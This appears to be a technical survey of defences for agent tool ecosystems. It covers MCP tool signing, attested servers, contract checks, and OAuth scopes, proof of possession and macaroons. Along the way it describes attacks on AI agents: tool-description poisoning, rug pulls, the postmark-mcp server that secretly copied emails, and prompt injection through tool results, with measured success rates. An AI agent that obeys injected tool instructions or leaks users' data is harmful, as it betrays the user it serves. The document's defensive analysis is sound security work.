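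Shorter-lived access tokens alone might not have helped much, because the stolen material included refresh tokens, which a client exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. Larsen and colleagues do not give the lifetime of either kind, so nobody can calculate from their account how much a shorter lifetime would have helped. They do recommend session timeouts in Salesforce to limit how long a compromised session lasts. Tokens tied to a secret key would have been useless to the thief if Drift had stored the key separately.

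The addresses that the requests came from could also have revealed the theft. Google's list of suspicious addresses includes rented cloud servers and many exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A service that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own machines would have rejected most of these requests. The thief later deleted the query jobs, but this did not affect Salesforce's logs, so customers could still find out what data the thief had taken.

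Narrow scope did limit the damage in one respect, because the email tokens opened only the Google accounts that someone had connected to Drift, not others in the same company. The Salesforce data, by contrast, contained further credentials. The thief searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, searched its own stolen data and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, apparently in text that customers had sent to its support staff. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable such secrets, because each had its own issuer and its own expiry, if it had one.

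### Surveys of tool descriptions

As the `postmark-mcp` case shows, a tool's description need not match what its code does. Several research groups have studied this problem on a larger scale, and Chen and colleagues summarise two of the studies. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool descriptions are smelly!* (Hasan et al., 2026) found that most tool descriptions leave out things a model or a user would need to know. *Don't believe everything you read* (Li et al., 2026) found mismatches between servers and their descriptions across a whole registry.

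The two findings affect a user's approval differently. An underspecified description of a mail tool might not mention that the server keeps a copy of each message. The user then approves a vague description and can't later use it to determine whether the tool has overstepped. A description that contradicts the code is worse, because the user approves a false account of what the tool does. But a mismatch doesn't show intent to deceive, since a programmer may have hidden a feature on purpose or added one and forgotten to update the description.

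These studies compare a tool with its description at a single point in time. Finding out whether an approved tool stays the same requires checking it again later.

### Sixteen servers tested over eleven weeks

Chen and colleagues did this for a small group of published servers, in the census that found 7 of 59 tools had changed. They searched public registries for servers that came from a reputable publisher, had many downloads, needed no access key and offered read-only tools. They chose 18, 7 from MCP's official reference collection and 11 from the wider community. The servers covered tasks such as reading files, querying databases, searching documentation and reporting the weather. Two could not start without keys, which left 16.

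The researchers pinned the exact version of each server and called every tool with a set of valid inputs. They repeated each input three times, because some tools give different answers even when nothing has changed. Before comparing answers, they removed details expected to vary, such as timestamps. They sent the same inputs again after 1 day, after 22 days, and nine more times up to day 77. They scored the difference between old and new answers from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

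If a tool had given the same answers in its first three rounds, any later difference counted as a change. If its answers had varied from the start, the tool counted as changed only if they later differed by more than they had before. After one day, 12 tools gave different answers, but the researchers accepted the change as real for only 4 of them. Another 2 differences came from faults in the test equipment, and the rest were within the tools' usual variation.

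Seven tools on four servers changed in the end:

| Tool | Difference after 1 day | Difference from day 22 to day 77 | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather: current conditions | 1.00 | 1.00 throughout | New weather data |
| Weather: detailed forecast | 0.53 | Between 0.48 and 0.71 | New weather data |
| Weather: air quality | 0.25 | Between 0.23 and 0.29 | New weather data |
| Amazon documentation: recommended pages | 0.10 | Rose from 0.54 to 1.00 | Online service behind the tool, exact cause unknown |
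| File server: first tool | No change | 1.00 throughout | Different error messages after a reinstall |
| File server: second tool | No change | 1.00 throughout | Different error messages after a reinstall |
| Reference server: one tool | No change | 0.80 throughout | Different error messages after a reinstall |

The weather tools were working correctly. A tool that reports current conditions should give different answers as the weather changes, so a system that withdrew approval whenever an answer changed would reject it within a day.

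The documentation tool, which recommends pages on Amazon's cloud services, is harder to judge. By day 55, its answers to the same questions had nothing in common with the recorded ones, although the server's version number was the same as at the start and two other tools on the server had not changed. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the online service that the tool consults, but they did not identify a cause. The new recommendations may simply reflect new documentation. Even so, anyone who approved the tool because of its early answers relied on evidence that no longer describes it.

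The remaining three changes came from the user's side of the connection. Between day 1 and day 22, the researchers had to reinstall four servers from npm, at the same versions as before. The servers depend on a software development kit, which depends on an input-validation library and accepts any version of it within a range that spans two major versions. After the reinstall, the servers ran version 4.4.3 of the library, and three tools worded their error messages differently. The researchers had not recorded the earlier version of the library, so they claim only that the same servers, reinstalled at the same versions, gave different answers.

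Here the pin covered the server package but not its dependencies, so two people who approve the same version on different days may run different code. A lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency, can prevent this for software on the user's computer, but not for a remote service such as the one behind the documentation tool.

Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of the seven changes, but they did not have anyone classify each change as an attack or a legitimate update. The explanations are convincing for the weather data and the error messages, but less complete for the documentation tool.

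The researchers left three more tools out of the count, which would otherwise have been ten. Two belonged to a test server. Every call to them failed because the connection had closed, and only the type of failure had changed. The third lists the folders a file server may open. Its answer changed although neither its code nor any outside service had. Somebody had renamed a folder on the researchers' own machine, which left a link at the old location, and from day 69 the tool listed both the link and the folder it led to.

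The figure of 7 in 59, or about 12 per cent, depends on several accidents of this kind. If the researchers had not needed to reinstall the four servers, they would have counted four changed tools instead of seven. The three weather tools share a server, as do the two file tools, so the seven changes are not independent. For 18 of the 59 tools, every answer at the start was an error, so the test had no successful answers to compare with later ones and could have missed changes in how these tools handle successful requests.

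The selection of servers also limits the result. Widely downloaded servers from reputable publishers are poor places to look for malicious tools, and requiring tools to only read data and need no key excludes every mail tool. The 12 per cent therefore does not estimate how often tools like `send_email` change, let alone how often they become malicious. The line added to `postmark-mcp` would have scored 0.00 because the server's success message stayed the same.

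Descriptions can change as well as behaviour. In *Registry descriptions go stale unevenly*, which Chen and colleagues cite, Bharti (2026) tracked changes to descriptions across a registry for 89 days. The study covers far more servers than the census, but its data contain no tool responses, and Bharti says they cannot show behaviour.

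## Signed definitions, attested servers and contract checks

A client can detect a changed tool description only if it has kept something to compare it with. Hashes and signatures make the comparison easy, and several researchers have proposed ways to add them to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The proposals differ mainly in what the hash or signature covers: a tool's definition, the identity of its server, an agent's whole set of tools, or the package that contains the code.

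### Hashing, signing and pinning a definition

The basic procedure has five steps, shown here for the `send_email` tool from the quarterly report example.

1. The publisher puts the definition into canonical form, a fixed layout with, for instance, the fields in alphabetical order and no optional spaces. Without this step, two copies with the same content could have different hashes.
2. The publisher computes the hash of the canonical text. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that have the same hash.
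3. The publisher signs the result with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
4. The host verifies the signature and shows the definition to the user. If she approves, the host records the hash.
5. Each time the host loads the tool, it computes the hash again and compares it with the recorded one. If they differ, it refuses the tool or asks the user again.

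If the vendor adds a sentence about archiving to the description, the hash changes and the host stops at step 5. The check doesn't catch archiving code added without a change to the description, because the host never receives a remote server's code and can hash only the description.

The signature and the recorded hash protect against different things. If the vendor signs the new description, the signature is valid, and only the recorded hash reveals the change. But a host that relies on pinning alone accepts whatever it saw first. If that was a squatter's copy of `send_email`, the copy will pass every later comparison. A signature would expose it, provided the host already knew the real vendor's public key.

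An independent copy of the definition would also help at first contact, but the official MCP registry can't supply one. The registry checks who may publish under a namespace, the part of a server's name that identifies its publisher. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the whole registry in August 2026, found 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. None of the records contained a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one.

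When software runs on the user's own computer, the host can also hash the code and its dependencies. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) contrasts the official registry's open list with Docker's catalogue, which distributes verified servers as images. An image bundles a program with its dependencies, so pinning the image would have prevented the library change that altered three tools in the census by Chen and colleagues.

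In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that an approval should apply only to the exact code that somebody examined. In the seven agent programs they tested, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, a tool could keep its permissions after its code had changed. They also point out that this pinning blocks repairs as well as harmful updates until somebody approves the new version. They tried a compromise in which the host accepts an update if the new file is similar enough to the approved one. A threshold strict enough to stop all three of their harmful updates also rejected 22 of 40 legitimate ones.

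### ETDI: renewed approval for every new version

*ETDI* (2025) proposes the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, which builds the five steps into MCP. The provider signs a definition that includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs. Any change to the definition requires a new version and signature.

The client verifies the signature and then looks for an earlier approval of the same tool. If there is none, it asks the user to approve the tool. If the version and hash both match that approval, it accepts the tool. It asks the user again if the version is higher, or if the version is the same but the content has changed. If the version is lower, it logs a warning and leaves the decision to local policy.

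The permissions can correspond to OAuth scopes, which are named rights attached to an access token. An identity provider issues a token for one version of the tool with particular scopes. If the vendor later wants `send_email` to read the inbox as well, it needs another scope, a new version and the user's approval. This would prevent the quiet expansion of trusted servers that the NSA described, as long as the new function needs a scope the tool doesn't already have.

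The provider also supplies the hash of the server's API contract that *ETDI* would include. A dishonest provider could change the server and keep publishing the old hash, and the client could not detect this from the definition alone. The line added to `postmark-mcp` changed neither the definition nor the arguments the tool accepted, so it would probably not have triggered a new approval even if the developer had followed the rules.

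The proposal includes sample code but no experiment. It acknowledges that repeated approval requests could burden users, a problem that studies of real users address later.

### Signing servers, tool sets and packages

Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a check that a host runs before it uses a server. Metere works for Enclawed, the company whose agent software includes this check. The server publishes a small signed document with its identity, publisher, version and clearance, the level of sensitive data it may handle. The host rejects the server unless all of the following hold:

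- The document has a signature, and the signer's key is on the host's list of trusted keys.
- The key has not expired, and its owner may vouch for the stated clearance.
- The signature matches the document.
- The clearance is high enough for the data in question.
- The server's address is on the document's list of permitted addresses, if it has one.

The host also keeps a list of the tools the agent may use on each server. If the list for a mail server contains `create_draft` but no tool for deleting messages, the host refuses a request to delete a message before sending anything over the network. But the signed document contains no hash of the tool definitions, so an admitted server can rewrite the description of a listed tool. Metere leaves detecting such changes to a separate monitor.

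In Metere's largest test, a language model generated 27,025 different tool names meant to bypass the list and 14,378 forged documents. The host rejected them all. This is reassuring about programming errors but otherwise expected, since the host accepts only exact names and the model had no trusted signing key. A smaller set of tests was more informative because it exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which did not enforce the list of permitted addresses.

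*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, a protocol extension that gives each server a certificate stating its identity and the kinds of features it may offer. Every message carries an authentication code, a timestamp and a random number. The client rejects any message that is older than 30 seconds or repeats a number it has already seen, so an attacker can't record a genuine message and resend it. A certified server can still send a new tool description, because it authenticates that message like any other.

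Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, instead ties an agent's credentials to all its tools together. The agent's certificate contains the hash

*H*cert = SHA-256(canonical({(*id*ᵢ, *version*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ, *P*ᵢ)})),

where *h*ᵢ is a hash of tool *i* and *P*ᵢ is its set of permissions. When the agent requests access to a service, the verifier computes the same hash from the tools the agent has now. It grants access only if the two are equal. If an agent certified to write and test code acquires a web browser, it loses access until a person or an organisation authorises the new set.

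For an open-source tool, *h*ᵢ is the hash of the source code, so changing the code also ends access. For a closed-source tool, it covers only the public name, version and API schema. The archiving mail server would pass this check. A new description might pass too, since Zhou does not list descriptions among the hashed items.

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) addresses an earlier stage, the download of a package. Suppose a company keeps a package called `@acme/utils` in a private registry and an attacker uploads one with the same name and a higher version number to a public registry. The company's software may then install the attacker's package. In McCann's design, the publisher signs the package and the registry adds its own signature. Users record which registry's key is valid for which namespace, and their software rejects packages from any other registry. McCann, who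 works for the software company Mashin, compared eight package systems and found none that combined all these protections.

Requiring signatures from both the developer and the registry would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`. Its developer could have signed his own package, and npm, the registry users expected, could have added a valid signature. McCann says the design cannot prevent misleading names.

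The table shows how each design would treat the two changes to the mail tool.

| Design | What it binds | New description | New code behind the same description |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETDI | Definition, version and permissions | User must approve again | Accepted unless the signed contract hash changes |
| Attested admission | Server's identity, clearance and address | Accepted | Accepted |
| AttestMCP | Server's identity, kinds of features and messages | Accepted | Accepted |
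| Zhou's certificates | Agent's model and complete tool set | Access ends if the source code changes; a closed-source tool may pass | Access ends for an open-source tool; a closed-source tool passes |
| Registry provenance | Package contents, publisher and registry | Accepted once publisher and registry sign the new package | Accepted once publisher and registry sign the new package |

### Keys, revocation and the cost of an authority

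Every design needs a way to decide whose keys to trust. Under ETDI, tool providers hold the private keys, and clients get the public keys bundled with the host application, from a trusted registry, or through certificates. Metere leaves the choice to the host's operator. In strict mode, the software locks the list of trusted keys at startup so that an attacker can't add one while it runs.

Maloyan and Namiot compare three kinds of authority for issuing certificates. A single central authority is simple and can revoke certificates easily, but its failure or compromise affects everyone. In a federation, several authorities share the work, but coordinating them is complicated. A web of trust, in which participants vouch for one another, needs no central body but requires users to make difficult decisions.

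They choose a federation in which companies such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains would run authorities and recognise each other's certificates. A commercial publisher would prove that it controls its internet domain, and an open-source publisher that it controls its account on a package registry. The developer of `postmark-mcp` would have passed the second test easily, because he controlled his npm account. A certificate in his name would have helped only users who noticed that the name wasn't Postmark's.

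The certificate in Maloyan and Namiot's example lasts 365 days, so without revocation a stolen key could remain useful for most of a year. They propose that authorities revoke a compromised certificate within 4 hours in an emergency and within 24 hours otherwise. Clients would refresh their revocation information every hour, so in an emergency a client could still accept a compromised server for about five hours after the authority learned of the problem. The system does not yet exist, and they acknowledge that these targets would burden volunteers.

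Zhou's verifier checks for revocation each time an agent requests access. Metere's host checks the expiry date of the signer's key, if the key has one, but the signed document has no expiry date, and there is no channel for announcing that a key has been stolen. Metere lists adding both as future work.

McCann's registries publish the dates when each of their keys became valid and stopped being valid, so that replacing a key doesn't invalidate older packages. The user's software compares those dates with the date the registry accepted the package. A thief with an old key could presumably backdate a package, but McCann assumes that attackers cannot obtain the private keys of legitimate registries.

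Revoking a server's certificate doesn't cancel the access tokens that users have given the server. The issuers of those tokens have to revoke them separately, as Salesforce and Google did in the Drift case.

### Old versions with valid signatures

A signature stays mathematically valid after the software it covers becomes unsafe. Suppose version 3 of the mail tool leaks messages and the vendor fixes the leak in version 4. An attacker who controls the connection or the download site can still offer version 3 with its genuine signature. This is a rollback attack if the client has already seen version 4. If the client knows only version 3, the attacker can keep offering it and hide version 4, which is a freeze attack.

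The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, uses different defences against rollback and freeze attacks. The publisher's repository signs a list of current files that includes a version number and an expiry date. The client stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects any lower one, which prevents a rollback. This doesn't prevent a freeze, because the attacker's list has a version number no lower than the stored one. But if the list expires after a day, for example, the client detects a problem within a day, because the attacker can't produce a fresh list without the repository's key.

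With short expiry dates, the repository must keep signing new lists even when no software has changed, and a client with a wrong clock may reject a good list or accept an expired one. McCann notes that TUF also divides authority among several keys and can require more than one signature, so the theft of a single key does not necessarily compromise the system.

The MCP proposals adopt only parts of this. *ETDI* compares version numbers but lets local policy accept an older version. In its sample procedure, a client that accepts an older version saves it as the approved one, overwriting its record of the newer version. Metere's signed document contains a version number, but the verification procedure never compares it with an earlier one. AttestMCP's 30-second limit applies to messages, so a server can put an old definition into a new message.

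Two systems from the wider software industry add evidence about where a package came from. SLSA, a supply-chain security framework, uses a signed record to identify the source repository and build system that produced the package. Sigstore issues short-lived signing certificates tied to an online identity and records each signature in a public log, where a publisher can find signatures it did not make.

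If someone steals a publisher's npm account and uploads a package from his own computer, a missing build record could reveal the theft. But many legitimate packages lack one too. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of package registries, found signed build records for 51.4 per cent of popular npm packages and 25.9 per cent of randomly chosen ones. Of 188 packages with at least one stable release that had a signed build record, 19 later had a stable release without one. A host that rejected releases for this reason would have blocked updates from about a tenth of these packages.

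### Attack rates without protection

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) measured how often agents follow malicious instructions when nothing checks their tools. In July 2026 they tested 18 language models with 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and with a direct connection to each model. Each agent received a harmless request and had access to one legitimate server and one malicious one. A folder on the computer contained a secret. The 45 attack scenarios included instructions in tool descriptions, argument fields and tool results.

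The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent made a call that contained the attacker's address or the secret, read a planted file, or caused a request to reach the attacker's web server. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid tests, or 22.9 per cent. The web server received a request in 742 of the successful attacks and the secret in 255. In most of the others, the agent called the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call without sending anything on. A second complete run gave nearly the same overall rate.

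The choice of model made the largest difference. Attacks succeeded in 0.4 per cent of tests with Claude Fable 5 and 49.7 per cent with Amazon Nova Pro. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers included.

Eight of the frameworks had rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. The rate without any framework was 25.3 per cent, so these eight added essentially no protection on average. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6 per cent, because it does not load two tools with the same name, and 14 of the scenarios copied the name of a legitimate tool. This rule stops one form of tool squatting, but not copies with slightly different names. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6 per cent, because the part that carries out calls rarely completed outgoing ones. The highest rate was 34.4 per cent, for smolagents.

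None of the frameworks compares a tool's description with the version it loaded before, so none would detect even the simplest rug pull. Shaikh and Montaruli also tested a scanner that searches descriptions for suspicious patterns. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. They sent five reports about these problems to four vendors, who rejected all five.

The experiment did not include signatures. They would not have helped if the host accepted unknown signers, because the attacker could have signed the malicious server.

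### Attack rates with AttestMCP

Maloyan and Namiot compared attacks with and without their protections. They used five servers, including one built to attack, and three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Of the 847 attack scenarios, 710 came from two existing collections and 137 were new. They ran the attacks with the same tools connected directly to the model, then through ordinary MCP, then through MCP with AttestMCP.

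| Attack | Direct connection | MCP | AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attack that spreads from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Text that a server submits to the model | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| All attacks | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per message when the client had to validate a certificate and 2.4 milliseconds when it had already validated it. A model typically takes between half a second and two seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

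Besides using certificates and authenticated messages, AttestMCP marks text that comes from a server and restricts the flow of data between servers. The researchers tested all these changes together, so their results don't show how much of the fall from 52.8 to 12.4 per cent came from the certificates and authentication. They credit the two largest improvements to the marking and the restrictions. This is plausible, because authenticating a message doesn't stop a malicious instruction inside a document that an honest server has retrieved.

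In a separate test, the researchers tried three levels of restriction on data transfers against attacks that spread between servers. With no restriction, 61.3 per cent of these attacks succeeded and agents completed 94.2 per cent of their ordinary tasks. When the user had to approve each transfer, the figures were 31.7 and 87.4 per cent. With a complete ban, only 8.7 per cent of attacks succeeded, but agents completed just 61.8 per cent of tasks.

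AttestMCP's stated default is to ask the user, but its attack rate of 8.7 per cent in the main results matches the rate under the complete ban. If the main test used the ban, the overall rate of 12.4 per cent understates the attack rate under the default setting, and the ban also made many tasks fail. The measurements also assume that users read each approval request carefully, and nobody tried to attack AttestMCP itself.

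### ToolContractGate

*ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) presents a program that checks each tool call against a stored contract. The contract is based on an OpenAPI file, a standard description of the requests a service accepts and its replies. It adds the operator's rules, such as the rights a caller needs and whether the tool may change or delete data. At startup, the program compares the OpenAPI file's hash with the approved hash in the contract. It then runs ten checks on each call.

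| Check | Problem it detects | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | No contract exists for the given identifier | Block |
| Version | The call uses a version that the contract doesn't allow | Block |
| Tool | The call names a different tool from the contract | Block |
| Scope | The caller lacks a required right | Block |
| Input | The arguments don't fit the schema | Block |
| Provenance | The OpenAPI file was missing or altered at startup | Block |
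| Side effects | The call declares stronger effects than the contract permits | Block |
| Confirmation | The call states that nobody gave a required confirmation | Block |
| Size | The arguments exceed the size limit | Warn |
| Audit class | The call declares a lower audit level than the contract requires | Review |

A warning lets the call proceed, and a review holds it for a person to decide. The program only returns a decision, so the host must carry it out. In a trial mode, the program records what it would have blocked but permits every call.

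Gupta tested it on 45 constructed cases, 35 with a planted fault and 10 without. It flagged all 35 faults, blocking 29, holding 3 for review and giving warnings for 3 oversized inputs. Checking only the input schema caught 8 of the 35. The other 27 included faults that an input schema can't reveal, such as calls to the wrong tool, calls without a required right, and calls that explicitly reported that a required confirmation had not been given. None of the 10 safe cases led to a block or a review.

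This is good evidence that the program carries out its own rules, but much weaker evidence about faults in real systems, because the categories of faults closely follow the checks. The ten safe cases can't establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if they were a random sample of real calls, a true rate of about 26 per cent would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. Gupta ran each case in 20 combinations of modes and settings, so the 900 results come from only 45 cases.

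None of the 45 cases tested provenance, so turning off that check did not change the number of faults found. Turning off the version check left 3 faults undetected, and turning off the schema check left 8. Gupta tested the file hash separately. When he edited an OpenAPI file while the program was running, the program's decisions did not change. It detected the altered file and blocked the affected calls only after a restart.

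The program could recompute the hash before every call or at regular intervals. It could also use files that nobody can alter and replace the whole contract when a new version arrives. Gupta discusses these options but did not measure them. Even a fresh hash would cover only the stored description of the service, not the code that runs behind it.

Several checks also rely on what the call declares. If a call omits its side effects, the program skips the side-effect check. Gupta acknowledges that if a tool described as read-only starts writing records, its calls can pass all ten checks. The mail server that secretly copies every message would also pass, because the call names the right tool, its arguments fit the schema and it doesn't declare the copying.

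### Signed code that does harm

Critics of signing can point to the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library widely used on Linux. According to Kan and colleagues, a maintainer spent about two years gaining trust before adding it. Correct signatures could not have protected users, because the harmful code came from someone entitled to release it. Nor can signatures protect customers from a mail vendor that decides to read their messages.

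Signatures still limit who can attack the user, although this objection is right about what they prove. Instead of just altering a download or imitating a server, an attacker must be the publisher, deceive the publisher or steal a key. A verified publisher also gives the host something definite to revoke after an attack, which a name that anyone can copy does not.

Kan and colleagues propose limits on which files, networks and other services even a correctly signed tool can access while it runs. For a mail server on the user's computer, the operating system could block every connection except the one to the mail provider. This would stop the server from sending the quarterly report directly to an attacker, but not from sending a blind copy through the provider.

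## Permissions that are narrow and expire

A correctly signed mail tool still needs a credential to send anything. If that credential allows any kind of mail to be sent for a year, a malicious tool, a misled agent or a thief can do a lot of harm with it. The issuer can reduce the harm by limiting what the credential permits, where it works, who can use it and how long it lasts.

### Bearer tokens and scopes

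*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines the standard for bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. In the quarterly report example, the mail server would accept the user's token even from someone who found it in a log file.

The standard relies mainly on keeping the token secret and short-lived. Clients must send it only over encrypted connections and should keep it out of web addresses, which browsers and servers may log. Every token must have a limited lifetime, and issuers should choose an hour or less. The issuer must also protect the contents against changes, typically with a signature, or a holder could write in a later expiry date. The token can instead be a random string with no contents, but then the server may have to look up its permissions with the issuer.

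Scopes are OAuth's basic restriction on what a token permits, and each authorization server defines its own. A thief who steals a token with only the scope `mail.send` can't read the user's inbox, provided the mail server checks the scope. But the thief can send any message to anyone, because the scope restricts only the kind of action, not the recipients or content.

### Four further OAuth restrictions

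A token can name the server that may accept it. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, has the client state the server's address when it requests a token, and the authorization server should then restrict the token to that address. A mail server can then check that a token was issued for it, as MCP has required since June 2025, and refuse one meant for a calendar server.

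The protection weakens if one token names several servers, because each can then use it at the others. The token's scopes also apply at every server it names, so a token with the scopes "read" and "write" for a mail server and a calendar server permits both actions at both. Campbell and colleagues therefore encourage clients to name one server per token. The refresh token that comes with a narrow access token still covers everything the user originally granted, so a thief gains more from stealing the refresh token. Naming one server also doesn't stop a thief from using the token at that server, or a dishonest mail server from misusing the tokens meant for it.

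Scopes are also too coarse for a request such as "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A", an example from Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*. Their extension replaces the single word with a structured description. For the quarterly report, it might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "outgoing_mail",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "locations": ["https://mail.example.com"],
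  "recipient": "auditor@example.org"
}
```

The standard provides the fields `type`, `actions` and `locations`, but the mail service would have to define `recipient` itself. The authorization server asks the user to consent to the description and attaches it to the token, and the mail server enforces it. The authorization server must reject any request that contains an unknown field, so a misspelt restriction causes an error instead of being ignored.

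A thief or a misled agent cannot use this token to send the report to a stranger, but could still use it to send the auditor a hundred messages, because none of the standard's common fields limits the number of uses. Narrowing an existing grant is also difficult because, as Lodderstedt and colleagues point out, there is no general way to tell whether one description permits less than another. For example, "write" includes reading in one service but may not in another, so each service needs its own rules for the comparison.

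None of these restrictions makes a copied token useless. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which the MCP maintainers have put on their roadmap, does this by tying the token to a key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe the procedure:

1. The client creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. It signs its request for a token with the private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the matching public key.
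3. For every later request, the client signs a new proof. This contains the type of request, the address it goes to, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The mail server accepts the request only if the proof is recent, matches the request and comes from the key tied to the token.

Someone who finds the token in a log can't sign a proof. A thief who also intercepts a proof can reuse it at the same address until it is too old, which should take seconds or minutes. A server can prevent this by storing the identifiers of the proofs it receives, but Fett and colleagues note that this may not be feasible when several machines answer at one address without shared storage. The July 2026 revision of MCP encourages operators to run servers with that setup.

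The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request. If the mail server receives all its tool calls at one address, a proof made for a message to the auditor would also be valid for a message to anyone else. The encrypted connection has to prevent that substitution. DPoP doesn't help if an attacker can run code inside the client, because that code can request signatures even when the key can't leave the machine. It doesn't help against prompt injection either, because the legitimate host signs the proof for a call that the attacker chose.

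Such an attacker can also prepare proofs in advance by dating them in the future. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a bank computer and later uses them elsewhere, out of reach of the bank's audit controls. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the server recently issued.

The last restriction concerns tokens that pass through several programs. The mail server has to call a mail provider on the user's behalf, and the provider should know who is calling. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how the mail server exchanges the user's token at the authorization server for a new one to use with the provider. The new token can grant fewer permissions, and in one of the standard's examples it lasts one minute.

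The new token can name only the user, which the standard calls impersonation, or it can also name the mail server as the party acting for her, which is delegation. Delegation doesn't prevent unwanted messages, but if the provider finds one, it can tell from its log that the mail server sent it and that the user didn't send it directly.

A token can also list earlier parties, such as an agent that handed the job to a sub-agent, but Jones and colleagues specify that only the current party counts in access decisions and that the earlier ones are for information. Two proposals, both drafts and not standards, address longer chains. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the list from one exchange to the next, and they define six ways to do it.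 In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) wants a consistent way to represent agents that act for users.

### A macaroon for one email

A macaroon is a credential that any holder can narrow without asking anyone, whereas with OAuth the host has to ask the authorization server for a narrower token. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed macaroons to replace web cookies, which are easy to steal and carry broad authority (*Macaroons*, 2014).

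A macaroon depends on a keyed hash called HMAC, which computes a short code from a text and a secret key. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, and the code doesn't reveal the key. Birgisson and colleagues chain these codes, using each one as the key for the next.

Suppose the mail provider issues macaroons and holds a secret key *k*. When the user connects her account, the provider computes *T*₀ and gives it to her host. At 10:00, the host wants the mail server to send the quarterly report, so it adds three limits. In simplified form, the calculation is:

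```
T0 = HMAC(k,  "account 4711: send mail")
T1 = HMAC(T0, "only recipient: auditor@example.org")
T2 = HMAC(T1, "one message, number 8351")
T3 = HMAC(T2, "expires at 10:10")
```

The host gives the mail server the four texts and *T*₃, but not the earlier codes. The mail server sends these to the provider with the message. The provider repeats the calculation starting from *k* and compares its result with *T*₃. If they match, it checks that the auditor is the only recipient, that nobody has used number 8351 and that it is not yet 10:10. It refuses the message if any check fails or if it doesn't recognize one of the limits.

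The mail server can add a limit of its own, such as a maximum size, by computing *T*₄ from *T*₃. To remove the expiry time, it would need *T*₂, which it can't calculate from *T*₃. If it changes the recipient in the text, the provider's calculation gives a different result and the check fails. Adding "expires at 11:10" doesn't extend the permission either, because all the limits apply together. Madden (2024) describes the same rule for macaroons in OAuth, where the earliest expiry time applies.

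The limit on recipients would have stopped the blind copies in the `postmark-mcp` case. But the malicious server would still have received the text of every message and could have sent it to its developer another way.

The limit to one message differs from the other two because the provider can't check it from the macaroon and the message alone. Copies of a macaroon are identical, and the chain of hashes doesn't record how often they have been presented. The provider has to store number 8351 when it accepts the message, and must check and store the number in a single step, or two requests that arrive together could both succeed. If it runs several machines, they must share this record. The expiry time lets the provider delete the number soon after 10:10. Without one, it would have to keep every number for as long as *k* remained in use.

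Remembering the number also prevents the report from being sent twice when a reply is lost. If the provider sends the report but the agent never receives the confirmation, the agent may try again with the same macaroon, and the provider will refuse the duplicate.

A macaroon is still a bearer token, as Hacking Distributed (2014) points out, so a thief who copies the finished macaroon before the mail server uses it can send one message to the auditor. The limits restrict only the copy that the host passes on. The host still has *T*₀, which permits any message to anyone, so the host's own code has to store *T*₀ and add the limits. If the planner held *T*₀, a hidden instruction could cause it to leave the limits out.

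Anyone who can check these macaroons can also create them, because both tasks require *k*. This works for a provider that checks its own macaroons but is awkward when many companies need to check the same credential. Biscuit, an open-source token format, uses public-key signatures instead. Each block of limits contains a new public key, and the holder adds the next block by signing it with the matching private key. A service needs only the issuer's public key to check the whole chain, and it can't create tokens with that key. Biscuit's limits are written in a small logic language, which can express more than a list of fixed conditions but is harder to write correctly.

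Madden lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use macaroons, and describes the library that comes closest to a standard as quirky and not widely liked. However, a macaroon can carry the usual OAuth fields as limits, including the field that ties a token to a key, so an issuer can combine macaroons with proof of possession.

### Leases, events and revocation lists

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, used time limits for a different problem, keeping copies of files up to date. According to emptysqua.re's review, also titled *Leases*, the workstations on a network shared one file server. A workstation that reads a file keeps a copy and receives a short lease on it. If somebody else wants to change the file during the lease, the server first asks the leaseholder for permission. If the leaseholder has crashed and doesn't answer, the server waits until the lease ends and then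 makes the change.

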